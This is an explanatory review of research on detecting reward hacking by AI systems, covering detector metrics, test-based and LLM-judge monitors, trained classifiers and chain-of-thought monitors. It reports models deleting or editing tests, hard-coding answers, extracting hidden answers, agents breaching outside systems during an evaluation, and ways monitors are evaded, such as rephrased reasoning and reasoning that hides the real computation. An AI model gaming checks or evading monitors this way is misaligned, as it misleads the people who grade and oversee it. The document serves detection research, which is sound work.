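# Detecting reward hacking from behaviour and from internal representations

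## What reward hacking is and how a detector of it is scored

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns an AI system a high score on the measure its developers use to train or grade it, while failing at the task they intended. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a system makes many attempts, receives a number (the reward) for each, and shifts towards whatever raised that number. Developers can rarely compute a score that expresses what they want, called the *true reward*, so they optimise a stand-in, called the *proxy reward*. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites the example of a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track.

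For a large language model, the proxy may be a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer, a rating from another AI, or an automatic check such as unit tests, which run code on known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes all of these as lossy compression, because many different outputs, some of them worthless, get the same score.

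Suppose a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, has to fix a bug in a program. One test fails because of the bug, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if every test passes. It can repair the code. It can delete the failing test, which is the example *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses to introduce the problem. Or it can special-case the visible inputs, which means leaving the bug in place and adding a line that returns the expected answer for any input in the test file. All three earn the proxy reward of 1 for passing the tests, but only the repair earns the true reward.

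### The formal definition

A *policy*, written π, is a system's rule for choosing actions in each situation, and J(π) is the total reward it collects on average. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

If J₁ is the proxy and J₂ is the true reward, moving from π to π′ raises the score but makes the outcome worse. In the coding example, π might fix what it can and leave the other tests failing, while π′ deletes every failing test.

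Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values the rooms equally. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, while the owner prefers the two clean rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because it never reverses the owner's ranking of two cleaning plans. Such proxies are rare, because Skalse and colleagues prove that when the set of policies includes all those that choose actions at random, with any probabilities, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant.

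They concede that the definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy may never be hacked. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start instead from a *base policy*, the ordinary behaviour a designer has in mind when choosing the proxy. For example, average vehicle speed is a fair proxy for short commutes as long as people drive the way they usually do. Under their definition, a proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces, and hacking has occurred if optimising the proxy makes the true reward lower than it was under the base policy.

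Both definitions compare policies by their averages over many runs, but a detector has to judge a single *trajectory*, the full record of one attempt (prompt, reasoning, actions, results and final files). Experimenters therefore need a rule for deciding whether a single trajectory is a hack. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) counts a solution as a hack if it scores at least 0.8 on the proxy reward and under 0.1 on a trusted "gold" reward.

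### Where a detector can look

Between the prompt and the reward lies a chain of things that a detector might read.

| Link | In the coding example | What reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The task, the faulty code, the visible tests | Nothing yet: the agent has not acted |
| Activations | Numbers inside the network as it reads and writes | Probes and other internal detectors |
| Written reasoning | A remark that the test "looks outdated" | Chain-of-thought (CoT) monitors |
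| Actions | The command that deletes the test | Behavioural monitors of commands and edits |
| Final files | A test file that is one test shorter | File comparisons, code review, extra tests |
| Reward | 1 | The grader, which cannot separate a repair from a deletion |

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector, a long list of numbers, for that token. These vectors are called activations, and the model uses the last layer's vector to compute the probabilities of the next token. Jiang and colleagues write $h_\ell[t]$ for the activation at layer ℓ and token t. Their model, Qwen3-8B, has 36 layers and may write up to 600 tokens per turn, so the tokens it writes in one turn can produce 21,600 vectors. The individual numbers have no meaning assigned by engineers, so researchers look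 for regularities across many runs, for instance with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that learns from labelled activations to tell hacks from honest runs.

The model computes activations for every token it reads or writes, so they are available throughout its reasoning and actions. A probe can therefore raise an alarm while the agent is still writing the command that deletes the test. Comparing test files can reveal the deletion only after it has happened.

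### Attempts, successes and silence

An agent that deletes one failing test gains nothing if another test still fails. Whether this unsuccessful shortcut counts as a hack depends on the definition, so Jiang and colleagues give each trajectory two labels, ACT and OUTCOME, each 1 or 0.

ACT is 1 if the final files show tampering with tests, hard-coded outputs, special-casing or some other bypass of the evaluation, whether or not the bypass worked. OUTCOME is 1 only if ACT is 1 and the run also passes the visible tests while failing a hidden set. The failed deletion is an attempt but not a successful exploit, so ACT is 1 and OUTCOME is 0. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors on each label separately, and the choice of label strongly affected what the detectors caught.

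Some attempts at reward hacking fail. In *EvilGenie*, a benchmark built to make cheating easy, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code sometimes hard-coded only a few of the tests and still failed the visible ones. Google's Gemini agent altered the testing script in one run even though its solution was correct. To account for such cases, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, sort runs into five categories: a hack, an attempted hack, a correct solution that also includes an attempted hack, a correct solution, and an honest failure.

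Which behaviour to label as reward hacking depends on how the labels will be used. Labels for correcting a benchmark score only need to cover exploits that worked, but labels for discouraging the behaviour in training should also cover failed attempts. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts every edit to the test files, regardless of the outcome, because the agent's instructions forbid such edits. It does not count reading those files.

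Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, call a hack *explicit* if the model's written reasoning shows it and *implicit* if the reasoning looks innocent. They hid the correct answers to maths problems in the prompt, disguised as problem numbers, and trained models that learned to use them. One model's working looked like an ordinary derivation, except for a mistake that led to the leaked number. In the agent tasks of *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), models with visible reasoning stated a rationale for 72% of their exploits, often citing efficiency. A monitor that relies on such statements would miss the other 28%.

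### Counting a detector's errors

Most detectors output a score and flag a run when its score exceeds a chosen threshold. A hack that scores below the threshold is a *miss*, and an honest run that scores above it is a *false positive*. *Recall* is the share of hacks that the detector flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of honest runs that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged runs that are hacks.

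Take 100,000 runs of which 1% are hacks, and a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest runs | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |
| All runs | 1,890 | 98,110 | 100,000 |

Precision is 900 out of 1,890, or 48%. Fewer than half the alarms are right, although the detector errs on only one honest run in a hundred, because there are 99 honest runs for every hack. With recall r, false-positive rate f and a share p of hacks,

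$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}.$$

In this example, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for nine in ten alarms to be correct. If half the runs were hacks, the detector in the table would have a precision of 99% with its original false-positive rate. Precision measured on a test set with many hacks is therefore a poor guide to precision in a deployment where hacks are rare. About a fifth of the test trajectories that Jiang and colleagues use contain a shortcut, and at that share the same detector would have a precision of roughly 96%.

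A hack rate of 1% is plausible. On the 145 *EvilGenie* problems with sound tests, Gabor and colleagues found hard-coded answers in 0.7% of runs by OpenAI's Codex and 2.1% of runs by Claude Code. On nine problems whose tests reject some valid solutions, the rates were 44% for Codex and 33% for Claude Code. The rate also depends on how reward hacking is defined. Another 20.7% of Claude Code's runs on the sound problems were "heuristic solutions", such as brute force on small inputs and a fixed guess on large ones, which Gabor and colleagues class as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking. Counting them as hacks would raise Claude Code's rate on those problems from about 2% to about 23%.

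*F1* combines precision and recall into one number, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Because it depends on precision, F1 also changes with the share of hacks. It is 0.62 in the worked example. Wang, Joshi and colleagues report their results as F1 scores.

*AUC* is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate. It does not depend on the share of runs that are hacks or on a choice of threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen hack scores higher than a randomly chosen honest run, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Jiang and colleagues compute AUC separately for each programming problem and average the results, because otherwise a detector could score well just by recognising the problems where hacking is more common.

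A detector can have a high AUC and still be useless as an alarm. Suppose 1% of honest runs score above every hack and the rest score below every hack. The AUC is then 0.99. But in the 100,000 runs above, any threshold low enough to catch a single hack also flags 990 honest runs, so precision can't get much above one half. Some experiments therefore report recall at a fixed false-positive rate. Wong and colleagues set this rate at 5% for their monitors, which would mean 4,950 false alarms and a precision of 15% in the worked example. However, their monitors work during training, where hacks can come to outnumber correct answers.

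In *Incident-Arena* (2026), a set of tasks for AI agents, several language models judged the same runs. They agreed more on how to rank the runs by suspiciousness than on the threshold for calling a run suspicious at all.

### Where the labels come from

Computing any of these numbers requires knowing which runs are hacks. The most common evidence comes from *held-out tests*, which the agent never sees. An agent that special-cased the visible inputs should pass the visible tests and fail the held-out ones. But an honest attempt that overlooks an edge case will give the same result, as happened in *EvilGenie*, and three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed both sets because the held-out tests covered too little.

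Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, require more evidence before they confirm a hack. The code must contain one of three known tricks (an early exit that reports success, for example), pass the ordinary grader, and fail a stricter grader on which the tricks have no effect. A trick's presence does not prove that it caused the pass, since that code may never run or the solution may be correct anyway, and a solution can fail the stricter grader for unrelated reasons. Together the conditions make a label hard to dispute, but they exclude every trick not on the list. Some of their models also hard-coded test cases, and those runs do not count as confirmed hacks.

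Removing the loophole is a more direct test when the experimenter planted it. Wang, Joshi and colleagues replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one and checked whether the model then failed. This test catches implicit hacks because it does not depend on the model's output mentioning the hack, but it cannot be used for loopholes nobody knows about.

For everything else, researchers use human reviewers and an *LLM judge*, a language model instructed to decide whether a trajectory contains a hack. On the sound *EvilGenie* problems, the better judges made at most one error each. But there were only 12 confirmed hacks, and Gabor and colleagues mainly hand-reviewed runs that an automatic method had flagged, so a hack that every method missed would usually not have been counted. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs.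 On 25 usable cases with human labels, chosen largely for their difficulty, each judge matched the human only 19 times. The judges agreed with each other on 23 of these cases, but the human disagreed with them on 5 of the 23, so agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right.

Some experiments assign labels without judging individual runs. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) takes its training examples from two versions of a model, one fine-tuned on reward hacks and one on harmless data, and labels each example by the version that produced it. An honest answer from the hacking version is therefore mislabelled as a reward hack.

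A detector trained on a judge's labels learns some of the judge's errors, probably the systematic ones more than the random ones. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that when a judge's verdicts serve as the reward, the trained model repeats the judge's systematic errors on new cases but mostly not its random ones. The experiment tested policies, so applying the result to detectors is a plausible inference. If a judge regularly misses a certain kind of special-casing, a probe trained on its labels will tend to miss it too. Those misses will then count as correct on a test set labelled by the same judge.

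Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the main obstacle to research on detecting deception is the lack of examples that can be labelled with confidence, where the label depends on what a model believes and intends. Reward hacking is easier to label, since a deleted test leaves a trace in the files, but label errors still limit how low an error rate anyone can measure. Jiang and colleagues checked their labels with unusual care. A second judge agreed on 95.9% of the trajectories it saw, and a human audit of 305 trajectories agreed on 97.0%. Labels that are wrong even 3% of the time cannot by themselves establish that a detector has a false-positive rate of 1%.

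## Monitors that read code, actions and outputs

A behavioural monitor uses only a system's outputs, which are its commands, edits, submitted files and any text it writes along the way. It needs no access to activations, so a company can run one on a model it rents from someone else. The methods differ mainly in what counts as evidence of a hack, which may be an unusual choice of actions, a failed test, a changed file or another model's verdict.

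### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

An early approach judged whole policies instead of single runs. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained reinforcement-learning agents of different sizes in simulations. In one simulation, the agent controlled cars merging onto a highway. The intended goal was short commutes, and the proxy reward was average speed. Small networks learned to merge by slightly slowing the other traffic. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp, which left those passengers stuck but raised the average speed because the more numerous cars on the highway never had to brake. For four of the nine proxies tested, the true reward fell sharply at some model size, and results from smaller models did little to predict the drop.

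They therefore set a detection task, Polynomaly, in which the detector never sees the true reward. It gets an unknown policy and a *trusted policy*, one that humans have checked and found acceptable, though not the best possible. The detector lets the unknown policy act. At regular intervals it takes the situation that policy has reached and computes how likely each policy would be to take each action there. This gives two probability distributions, P for the unknown policy and Q for the trusted one. One of the two distances that Pan and colleagues use is the Hellinger distance, which they define, for a finite set of actions, as

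$$H(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left(\sqrt{P(a)} - \sqrt{Q(a)}\right)^2.$$

The distance is 0 if the policies agree exactly and 1 if they have no action in common. In a simulated epidemic, for example, the policy can tighten, loosen or keep the current restrictions. If the unknown policy gives these actions probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on some day, and the trusted policy gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the distance for that day is 0.33. The policy's anomaly score is either the mean or the range of these distances over the run.

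AUC varied from 45% to 89% across five tasks and three such scores, and every score fell below 60% on at least one task. In the epidemic task, the mean Hellinger distance had an AUC of 59.5%, while the range had 88.1%. In a traffic task whose proxy measured speed only near the merge, the mean did better than the range, at 74.6% to 57.1%. An operator would have to know in advance which score suits the hack. The AUCs are also rough. The epidemic task has 13 policies, six of them problematic, which gives 42 pairs to rank, so reversing one pair changes the AUC by more than two points.

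A more serious problem is that the method measures how much a policy differs from the trusted one, and a policy can differ because it is better. The method also needs action probabilities in comparable situations. These are easy to get for a policy with three possible actions, but two honest programmers will seldom fix the same bug in the same way. Most detectors for coding agents therefore check whether the work in each individual run is sound.

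### Held-out tests

*EvilGenie* directly compares several such detectors. Gabor and colleagues took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks, and gave each agent a folder with the problem statement, a solution template, some test cases and the script that runs them. The agent had ten minutes and could edit everything in the folder. The researchers then checked the result with held-out tests, a check for changes to the test files, and LLM judges, and a human reviewed the runs that any of these detectors flagged.

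Gabor and colleagues held out 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agents. They flagged a submission if it passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. This flagged 14 submissions across Codex, Claude Code and Gemini. On review, seven were hacks, three were heuristic solutions and four were honest. Three of the honest ones used an algorithm that was too slow, and the fourth overlooked an edge case.

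Gabor and colleagues kept the rule of flagging a submission after one failed hidden test, because agents often combine a real algorithm with a few hard-coded answers, and such a mixture can pass most of the hidden tests. Requiring two failures would have avoided flagging the four honest submissions, each of which failed only one.

Even so, the rule missed as many hacks as it caught. According to the paper's breakdown, three of the missed hacks failed the visible tests, so they could not trigger an alarm, and four passed all the tests, including the hidden ones. Three of those four were on the nine problems with faulty tests, and the other was the Gemini run with a correct solution and an altered testing script.

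Held-out tests usually cost less to run than a language model acting as judge, and a comment planted in the submitted code cannot change their result.

### Checking the test files

A second detector compares the test files before and after the run and reports any difference. It is almost always right about whether a file changed, but it detected hacks poorly in *EvilGenie* because all but one of the confirmed hacks involved hard-coding answers in the solution file, which doesn't change the tests.

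The exception was the Gemini run just mentioned. The agent wrote in its reasoning that the script handled input and output wrongly, but its edits also removed the time limit. In five other runs, Gemini deleted the script, but only after its correct solution had passed. Gabor and colleagues suspect that training had taught it to clean up its own test files after finishing a job. They class the deletions as undesirable behaviour, not reward hacking, so only one of the six alarms on problems with sound tests was a hack.

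A harder kind of false alarm occurs when an agent fixes a faulty test in good faith. Some *EvilGenie* problems have faulty tests, and an agent that rewrites one to accept every valid answer has improved it. Gabor and colleagues grant that this could reasonably count as benign or even desirable. They make a similar point about ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests deliberately contradict the task, so any agent that passes must have cheated. Many of the hacks recorded there consist of correcting a wrong test, even though the instructions forbade this.

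The file comparison shows that the agent changed a test, but not whether it repaired or weakened it. If the instructions prohibit editing the tests, any edit is a violation, so the comparison is enough to detect it. Otherwise, someone has to read the edit.

### LLM judges

The monitor is increasingly another language model. In *EvilGenie*, the judge receives the problem statement and the final solution file, and returns a verdict (hack, heuristic solution or neither), a confidence score and supporting evidence. On 308 runs by Codex and Claude Code, OpenAI's GPT-5 as judge missed two of 12 hacks and flagged about 1% of the honest runs.

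Two of the judge's false alarms concerned code that computed the right answer, then compared it with a list of known values to print each one with exactly as many decimals as the tests required. A list of expected outputs in a solution file is normally a sign of hard-coding, but here it affected only the formatting. The two misses both came from a problem with an incorrect test case. The judge had no access to the test cases, so code written to satisfy the incorrect one could look like an ordinary mistake. Showing the judge the tests might have exposed the hack.

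The judges in *EvilGenie* read only short programs. In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used GPT-5 as a judge on its own, more complex tasks. Gabor and colleagues report that this judge again missed 16.7% of hacks but flagged 4.6% of honest runs. METR had found 18 hacks in 789 runs by GPT-5. In that many runs, with the same number of hacks, a judge with those error rates would correctly flag about 15 hacks and wrongly flag about 35 honest runs.

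*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a deliberately difficult benchmark for judges. It contains 517 conversations between a user and a coding agent, averaging 26 messages each. Of these, 249 are benign and 268 contain hacks from 54 categories. Some of the hacks involve tests, as in *EvilGenie*. In others, the agent extends a time limit instead of making the code faster, or floods a file with comments to satisfy a style check. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the conversations, with instructions to make the hacks subtle and the benign cases hard to recognise as such. Three software engineers then reviewed them and rejected about a fifth.

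The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it saw one trajectory at a time and 63% when it could compare several. Deshpande and colleagues call this score the Detection Rate and sometimes describe it as the share of hacks detected, but they define it as a *macro F1*, the average of two F1 scores, one for recognising hacks and one for recognising benign runs. On a set with these proportions, a coin toss would score about 50%, and a judge that never raised a false alarm but caught only one hack in eight would score 45%. Claude Opus 4.5 came close to this second pattern when it saw one trajectory at a time, with perfect precision and very low recall. The 63% therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.2 found 63% of the hacks, although the rise from 45% is good evidence that comparing trajectories helps.

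Deshpande and colleagues took the idea of comparing attempts from group relative policy optimisation, a common training method in which a model tries the same task several times and each attempt is rewarded relative to the others. Anyone training a model this way already has groups of attempts to show a judge. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose by 34 points when it was given ten trajectories together.

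Judges were also better at naming the kind of hack when 90% of the trajectories in a group were benign than when 25% were, presumably because they could see what ordinary work looked like. This is encouraging for deployment, where hacks are usually rare, but less so for training runs in which hacking has already become common.

Judges classified some hacks much better than others. Deshpande and colleagues distinguish *syntactic* hacks, which are visible in the form of the code, such as an altered test, from *semantic* hacks, which can be recognised only by working out what the task and its context allow. Judges scored between 0.6 and 0.95 for naming the right category of syntactic hacks, and between 0 and 0.4 for semantic hacks, which include leaked information and misuse of tools. Human reviewers did well on both. The scores cover only hacks that the judge had already detected, so they reflect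 how well it classifies hacks more than how many it misses.

Deshpande and colleagues read 34 trajectories for each model to see why judges overlook hacks. Often the user in the conversation had missed the hack and accepted the work, and the judge treated this acceptance as proof that nothing was wrong. Judges were also lenient when the agent openly described its shortcut, and they tended to attribute worthless implementations to poor engineering. Adding more judges would probably not help much, because the three best models agreed 90.9% of the time and a majority vote among them would repeat most of their errors.

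These results are based on synthetic conversations from one model and on judges that were current in January 2026. Newer judges may well do better. Testing any judge for deference to the user is still worthwhile, because real users often accept work without checking it.

### A small classifier trained on trajectories

Asking a frontier model to read every run also gets expensive. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) put the cost at about one US cent per run, and trained a replacement on a laptop in 15 hours. The replacement is an encoder, a small network that turns text into a vector, with 14 million parameters. They did not measure its cost, but their rough estimate is about one ten-thousandth of the frontier model's. The encoder reads the agent's text and commands but not its activations, so it is still a behavioural monitor.

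The training data come from Terminal-Wrench, a set of command-line tasks in which agents received instructions to cheat the program that checks their work. Belenky and colleagues describe each trajectory τ by three bits, R(τ): whether the run earned the reward, whether it did so by a hack, and whether the agent had instructions to hack. The encoder f maps each trajectory to a vector of length 1, and training pushes the distance between any two vectors towards the difference between their bits:

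$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{\binom{N}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \left( \lVert f(\tau_i) - f(\tau_j) \rVert_2 - \frac{2\,\lVert R_i - R_j \rVert_1}{3} \right)^2$$

Here N is the number of trajectories in a batch. A successful hack has the bits (1, 1, 1), and an honest success by an agent without instructions to hack has (1, 0, 0). They differ in two bits, so their target distance is 4/3. Two successful hacks have a target distance of 0. After training, a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) turns the vector into a probability that the run was a hack.

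| Detector | Test runs | AUC | Recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 690 | 0.947 | 0.830 |
| LLM judge (GPT-5.4) | 442 | 0.951 | 0.713 |
| Encoder | the same 442 | 0.965 | 0.906 |

The main comparison, in the first two rows, uses 690 runs for the encoder and 442 for the judge. In the 248 missing runs, agents had instructions to hack but did not earn the reward by hacking. Belenky and colleagues left these runs out because the judge gave them high suspicion scores, with a median of 0.94 out of 1, against 0.05 for runs by agents without such instructions. They argue that leftover talk of cheating raised the scores and that the judge shouldn't be marked down for this. But Terminal-Wrench describes some of these runs as attempts that earned no reward. If they include failed hacks, the high scores were right and the label is too narrow.

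On the 442 shared runs, the encoder does better on both measures. But every hack in that set comes from an agent instructed to cheat, and every honest run from an agent without those instructions, so a detector could score well by recognising traces of the instructions. Belenky and colleagues worked to remove such traces, and dropped 1,246 of 3,632 hacking trajectories because their text still mentioned the assignment. However, one of the three bits in the encoder's training target is whether the agent had those instructions. The encoder's 0.947 on the larger set is therefore more informative, though no judge's score on the same runs is available for comparison.

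The encoder relies mostly on the agent's written reasoning. Its AUC fell to 0.621 when that text was removed from the test runs, leaving only the task, the commands and their output. A second encoder, trained without the reasoning text, reached an AUC of 0.763 and caught 23% of hacks at a 5% false-positive rate. It did best when the agent had searched the system for the checking program or for hidden secrets. The hacks it missed consisted mostly of listing directories and reading files, which honest agents also do often.

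The detector depends on wording, so rephrasing can evade it. Belenky and colleagues had another model rewrite the reasoning in 30 detected hacks in neutral technical language, leaving the commands unchanged, and the detector missed seven of them. In an artificial sequence built to look honest, replacing one token raised the estimated probability of a hack from 0.003 to 0.877. The data cover only three agent models, so it is unknown how well the detector would work on others.

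Sometimes the output contains no evidence of reward hacking. In the leaked-answer experiment by Wang, Joshi and colleagues, a model that copied the answer gave the same number as a model that worked it out. No amount of training would let a monitor that sees only the final answer tell the two apart.

### What to do with a flagged run

Even when a monitor correctly flags cheating, evaluators must decide how to score the run, and that decision can matter more than the detector's accuracy. METR summarises a model's ability by its *50% time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In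 another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, according to Transformer's news article on the evaluation, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Counting the same runs as successes raises the estimate more than twentyfold, to nearly seven working weeks. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that tell strong models apart, which made the interval very wide.

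None of the three treatments gives METR the measurement it wanted. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so scoring the attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability. Any cheating that the detector missed is counted as success, which inflates the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the numbers a robust measurement.

METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, reasoning that OpenAI's monitoring would probably catch more dangerous tendencies too. By the same reasoning, a future model that triggered far fewer alarms could worry METR more, because it might have learned to evade detection.

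### From alarm to response

An alarm also has to reach someone who acts on it, which recall does not measure. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to solve their test tasks. A monitoring tool at OpenAI had flagged suspicious activity two weeks earlier, on 27 June. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), on-call staff traced the alert to the agents and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. About a month before that alert, an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission.

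Hugging Face discovered the break-in first. Its security system uses language models to sort real signals from daily noise, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that correlating those signals exposed the intrusion. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it with Hugging Face the next day, a week after the intrusion had ended. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

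## Monitors that read the model's written reasoning

Belenky and colleagues' encoder relied mostly on the agent's written reasoning, which can reveal a hack when the commands look ordinary. For example, an agent might write that the checker compares only one file, so putting the expected value there is enough to pass. A chain-of-thought (CoT) monitor looks for such remarks. It is usually a language model that receives a task and the reasoning another model wrote before answering, and returns a verdict.

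The monitor's instructions can be quite general. Wang and colleagues instruct their monitor to check whether the steps follow logically, whether the answer looks like a guess, and whether the model used outside information to change its answer. The monitor writes a short analysis and ends with a verdict of "genuine", "hacking" or "unclear".

A CoT monitor is still a behavioural monitor. The model produces its reasoning token by token, just as it produces its answer, and the text need not describe the computation behind that answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains an extreme example. OpenAI asked Astra, its flagship model, a history question and told it to think about something else. Astra filled its reasoning with descriptions of sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug near the window, then answered correctly. The computation that found the answer took place in the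 activations, and none of it appeared in the text that a monitor would read.

A model's written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to reach the answer. A model can do only so much computation per token, so in a long calculation it has to write out intermediate steps that later tokens can build on. Wang and colleagues changed the hints in their maths problems so that, instead of leaking the answer 12 directly, they leaked a small sum such as 3×3+3. Models took longer to learn to exploit these harder hints, but eventually earned almost full reward. They also had to work out the sum in writing, which allowed a monitor running Qwen2.5-72B to catch them, though it failed when the model only had to copy the answer.

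### Training on a misspecified reward

Experiments on chain-of-thought (CoT) monitors often plant a cue in the prompt, such as a note that a professor favours a certain answer. A model that uses the cue tends to mention it in its reasoning, so the monitor can succeed by matching that mention to the prompt. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) planted no cue. They trained two copies each of three open models, two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family and Nvidia's Nemotron. Both copies were trained on the same prompts, one with the true reward and the other with a proxy that favours different behaviour.

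The study used three tasks. In the length task, the prompt sets a word limit, and the proxy rewards only answers that exceed it. In the judge task, the model divides its preference between two answers that people rated equally, one labelled as Gemini's and one as Claude's, and the proxy reward is highest when the model gives Gemini 0.9. In the coding task, the proxy rewards only programs that pass at least one of ten tests and fail at least one. A word count of the output would expose the length hack, but the monitor sees only the task and the reasoning, and must predict from these whether the model is pursuing the stated goal.

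Yan and Hewitt score the monitor with *g-mean²*, the square of the geometric mean of two rates. The first is recall, also called the true-positive rate (TPR). The second is the true-negative rate (TNR), the share of honest runs that the monitor leaves alone. In the simpler version, which they call reward-intent g-mean², the monitor has to tell which copy wrote the reasoning:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}.$$

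The intervention version concerns the hacks themselves. Some outputs from the copy trained on the true reward also meet the definition of a hack, because an ordinary bug can make an output fail one test in ten. If $h_1$ is the hack rate after training on the proxy and $h_0$ is the rate after training on the true reward, the share of hacks due to the proxy is $(h_1 - h_0)/h_1$. Yan and Hewitt divide the monitor's recall by this share, cap the result at 1, and multiply it by the geometric mean of the true-negative rates for the two copies. For the smaller gpt-oss model on coding, $h_1$ is 0.67 and $h_0$ is 0.15, so a monitor needs to flag only 78% of the hacks for the recall term to reach 1.

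| Task | Hack rate after true reward | Hack rate after proxy | Intervention g-mean² | Reward-intent g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0% | 100% | 0.08 to 0.31 | 0.30 to 0.34 |
| Judge | 0% | 93 to 100% | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.01 to 0.04 |
| Coding | 11 to 15% | 59 to 67% | 0.00 to 0.27 | 0.01 to 0.26 |

The ranges cover the three models at the end of training, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the monitor. No score exceeds 0.34. Flagging runs by coin toss would give a reward-intent score of 0.25, which is higher than the monitor's score in five of the nine combinations of task and model. A score below 0.25 doesn't make the monitor worse than a coin toss, because most of its errors are missed hacks. A monitor that caught 18% of hacks, the average here, and raised no false alarms would score 0.18. Every run it flagged would be a hack, but it would miss about four hacks in five.

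The reasoning mostly stayed on the stated task. In the length task, models reasoned about keeping within the limit, then wrote answers up to three times as long as it allowed. In the judge task, they rarely discussed which model had written an answer. Yan and Hewitt attribute this to models reasoning mainly about the prompt, while training changes their output to suit the reward.

The monitor did succeed on some coding runs. When a gpt-oss model drafted its program in the reasoning, the monitor could check the draft against the problem and find the fault. In other training runs of the same models, with only the random seed changed, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code" and the monitor had nothing to check. For the smaller gpt-oss model, the spread in scores across three seeds is as large as the average score. On the length task, the monitor caught some runs whose reasoning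 listed many topics to cover. In both cases it predicted the output from a plan and didn't need an admission of cheating. A judge that read the finished program would have had much the same evidence.

A stronger monitor helped only where the written reasoning contained evidence of reward hacking. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini with the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna raised the average intervention score by 0.09 and the average reward-intent score by 0.12. The gains came from the length and coding tasks. On the judge task, the stronger monitor did no better because the bias seldom appeared in the reasoning.

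Sometimes reasoning that did not look suspicious to the monitor still steered the model towards the hack. Yan and Hewitt inserted the length-task reasoning into models that had never trained on the task, and those models exceeded the word limit in 85% to 93% of cases. They had set the limit so that only about a tenth of an untrained model's answers would exceed it.

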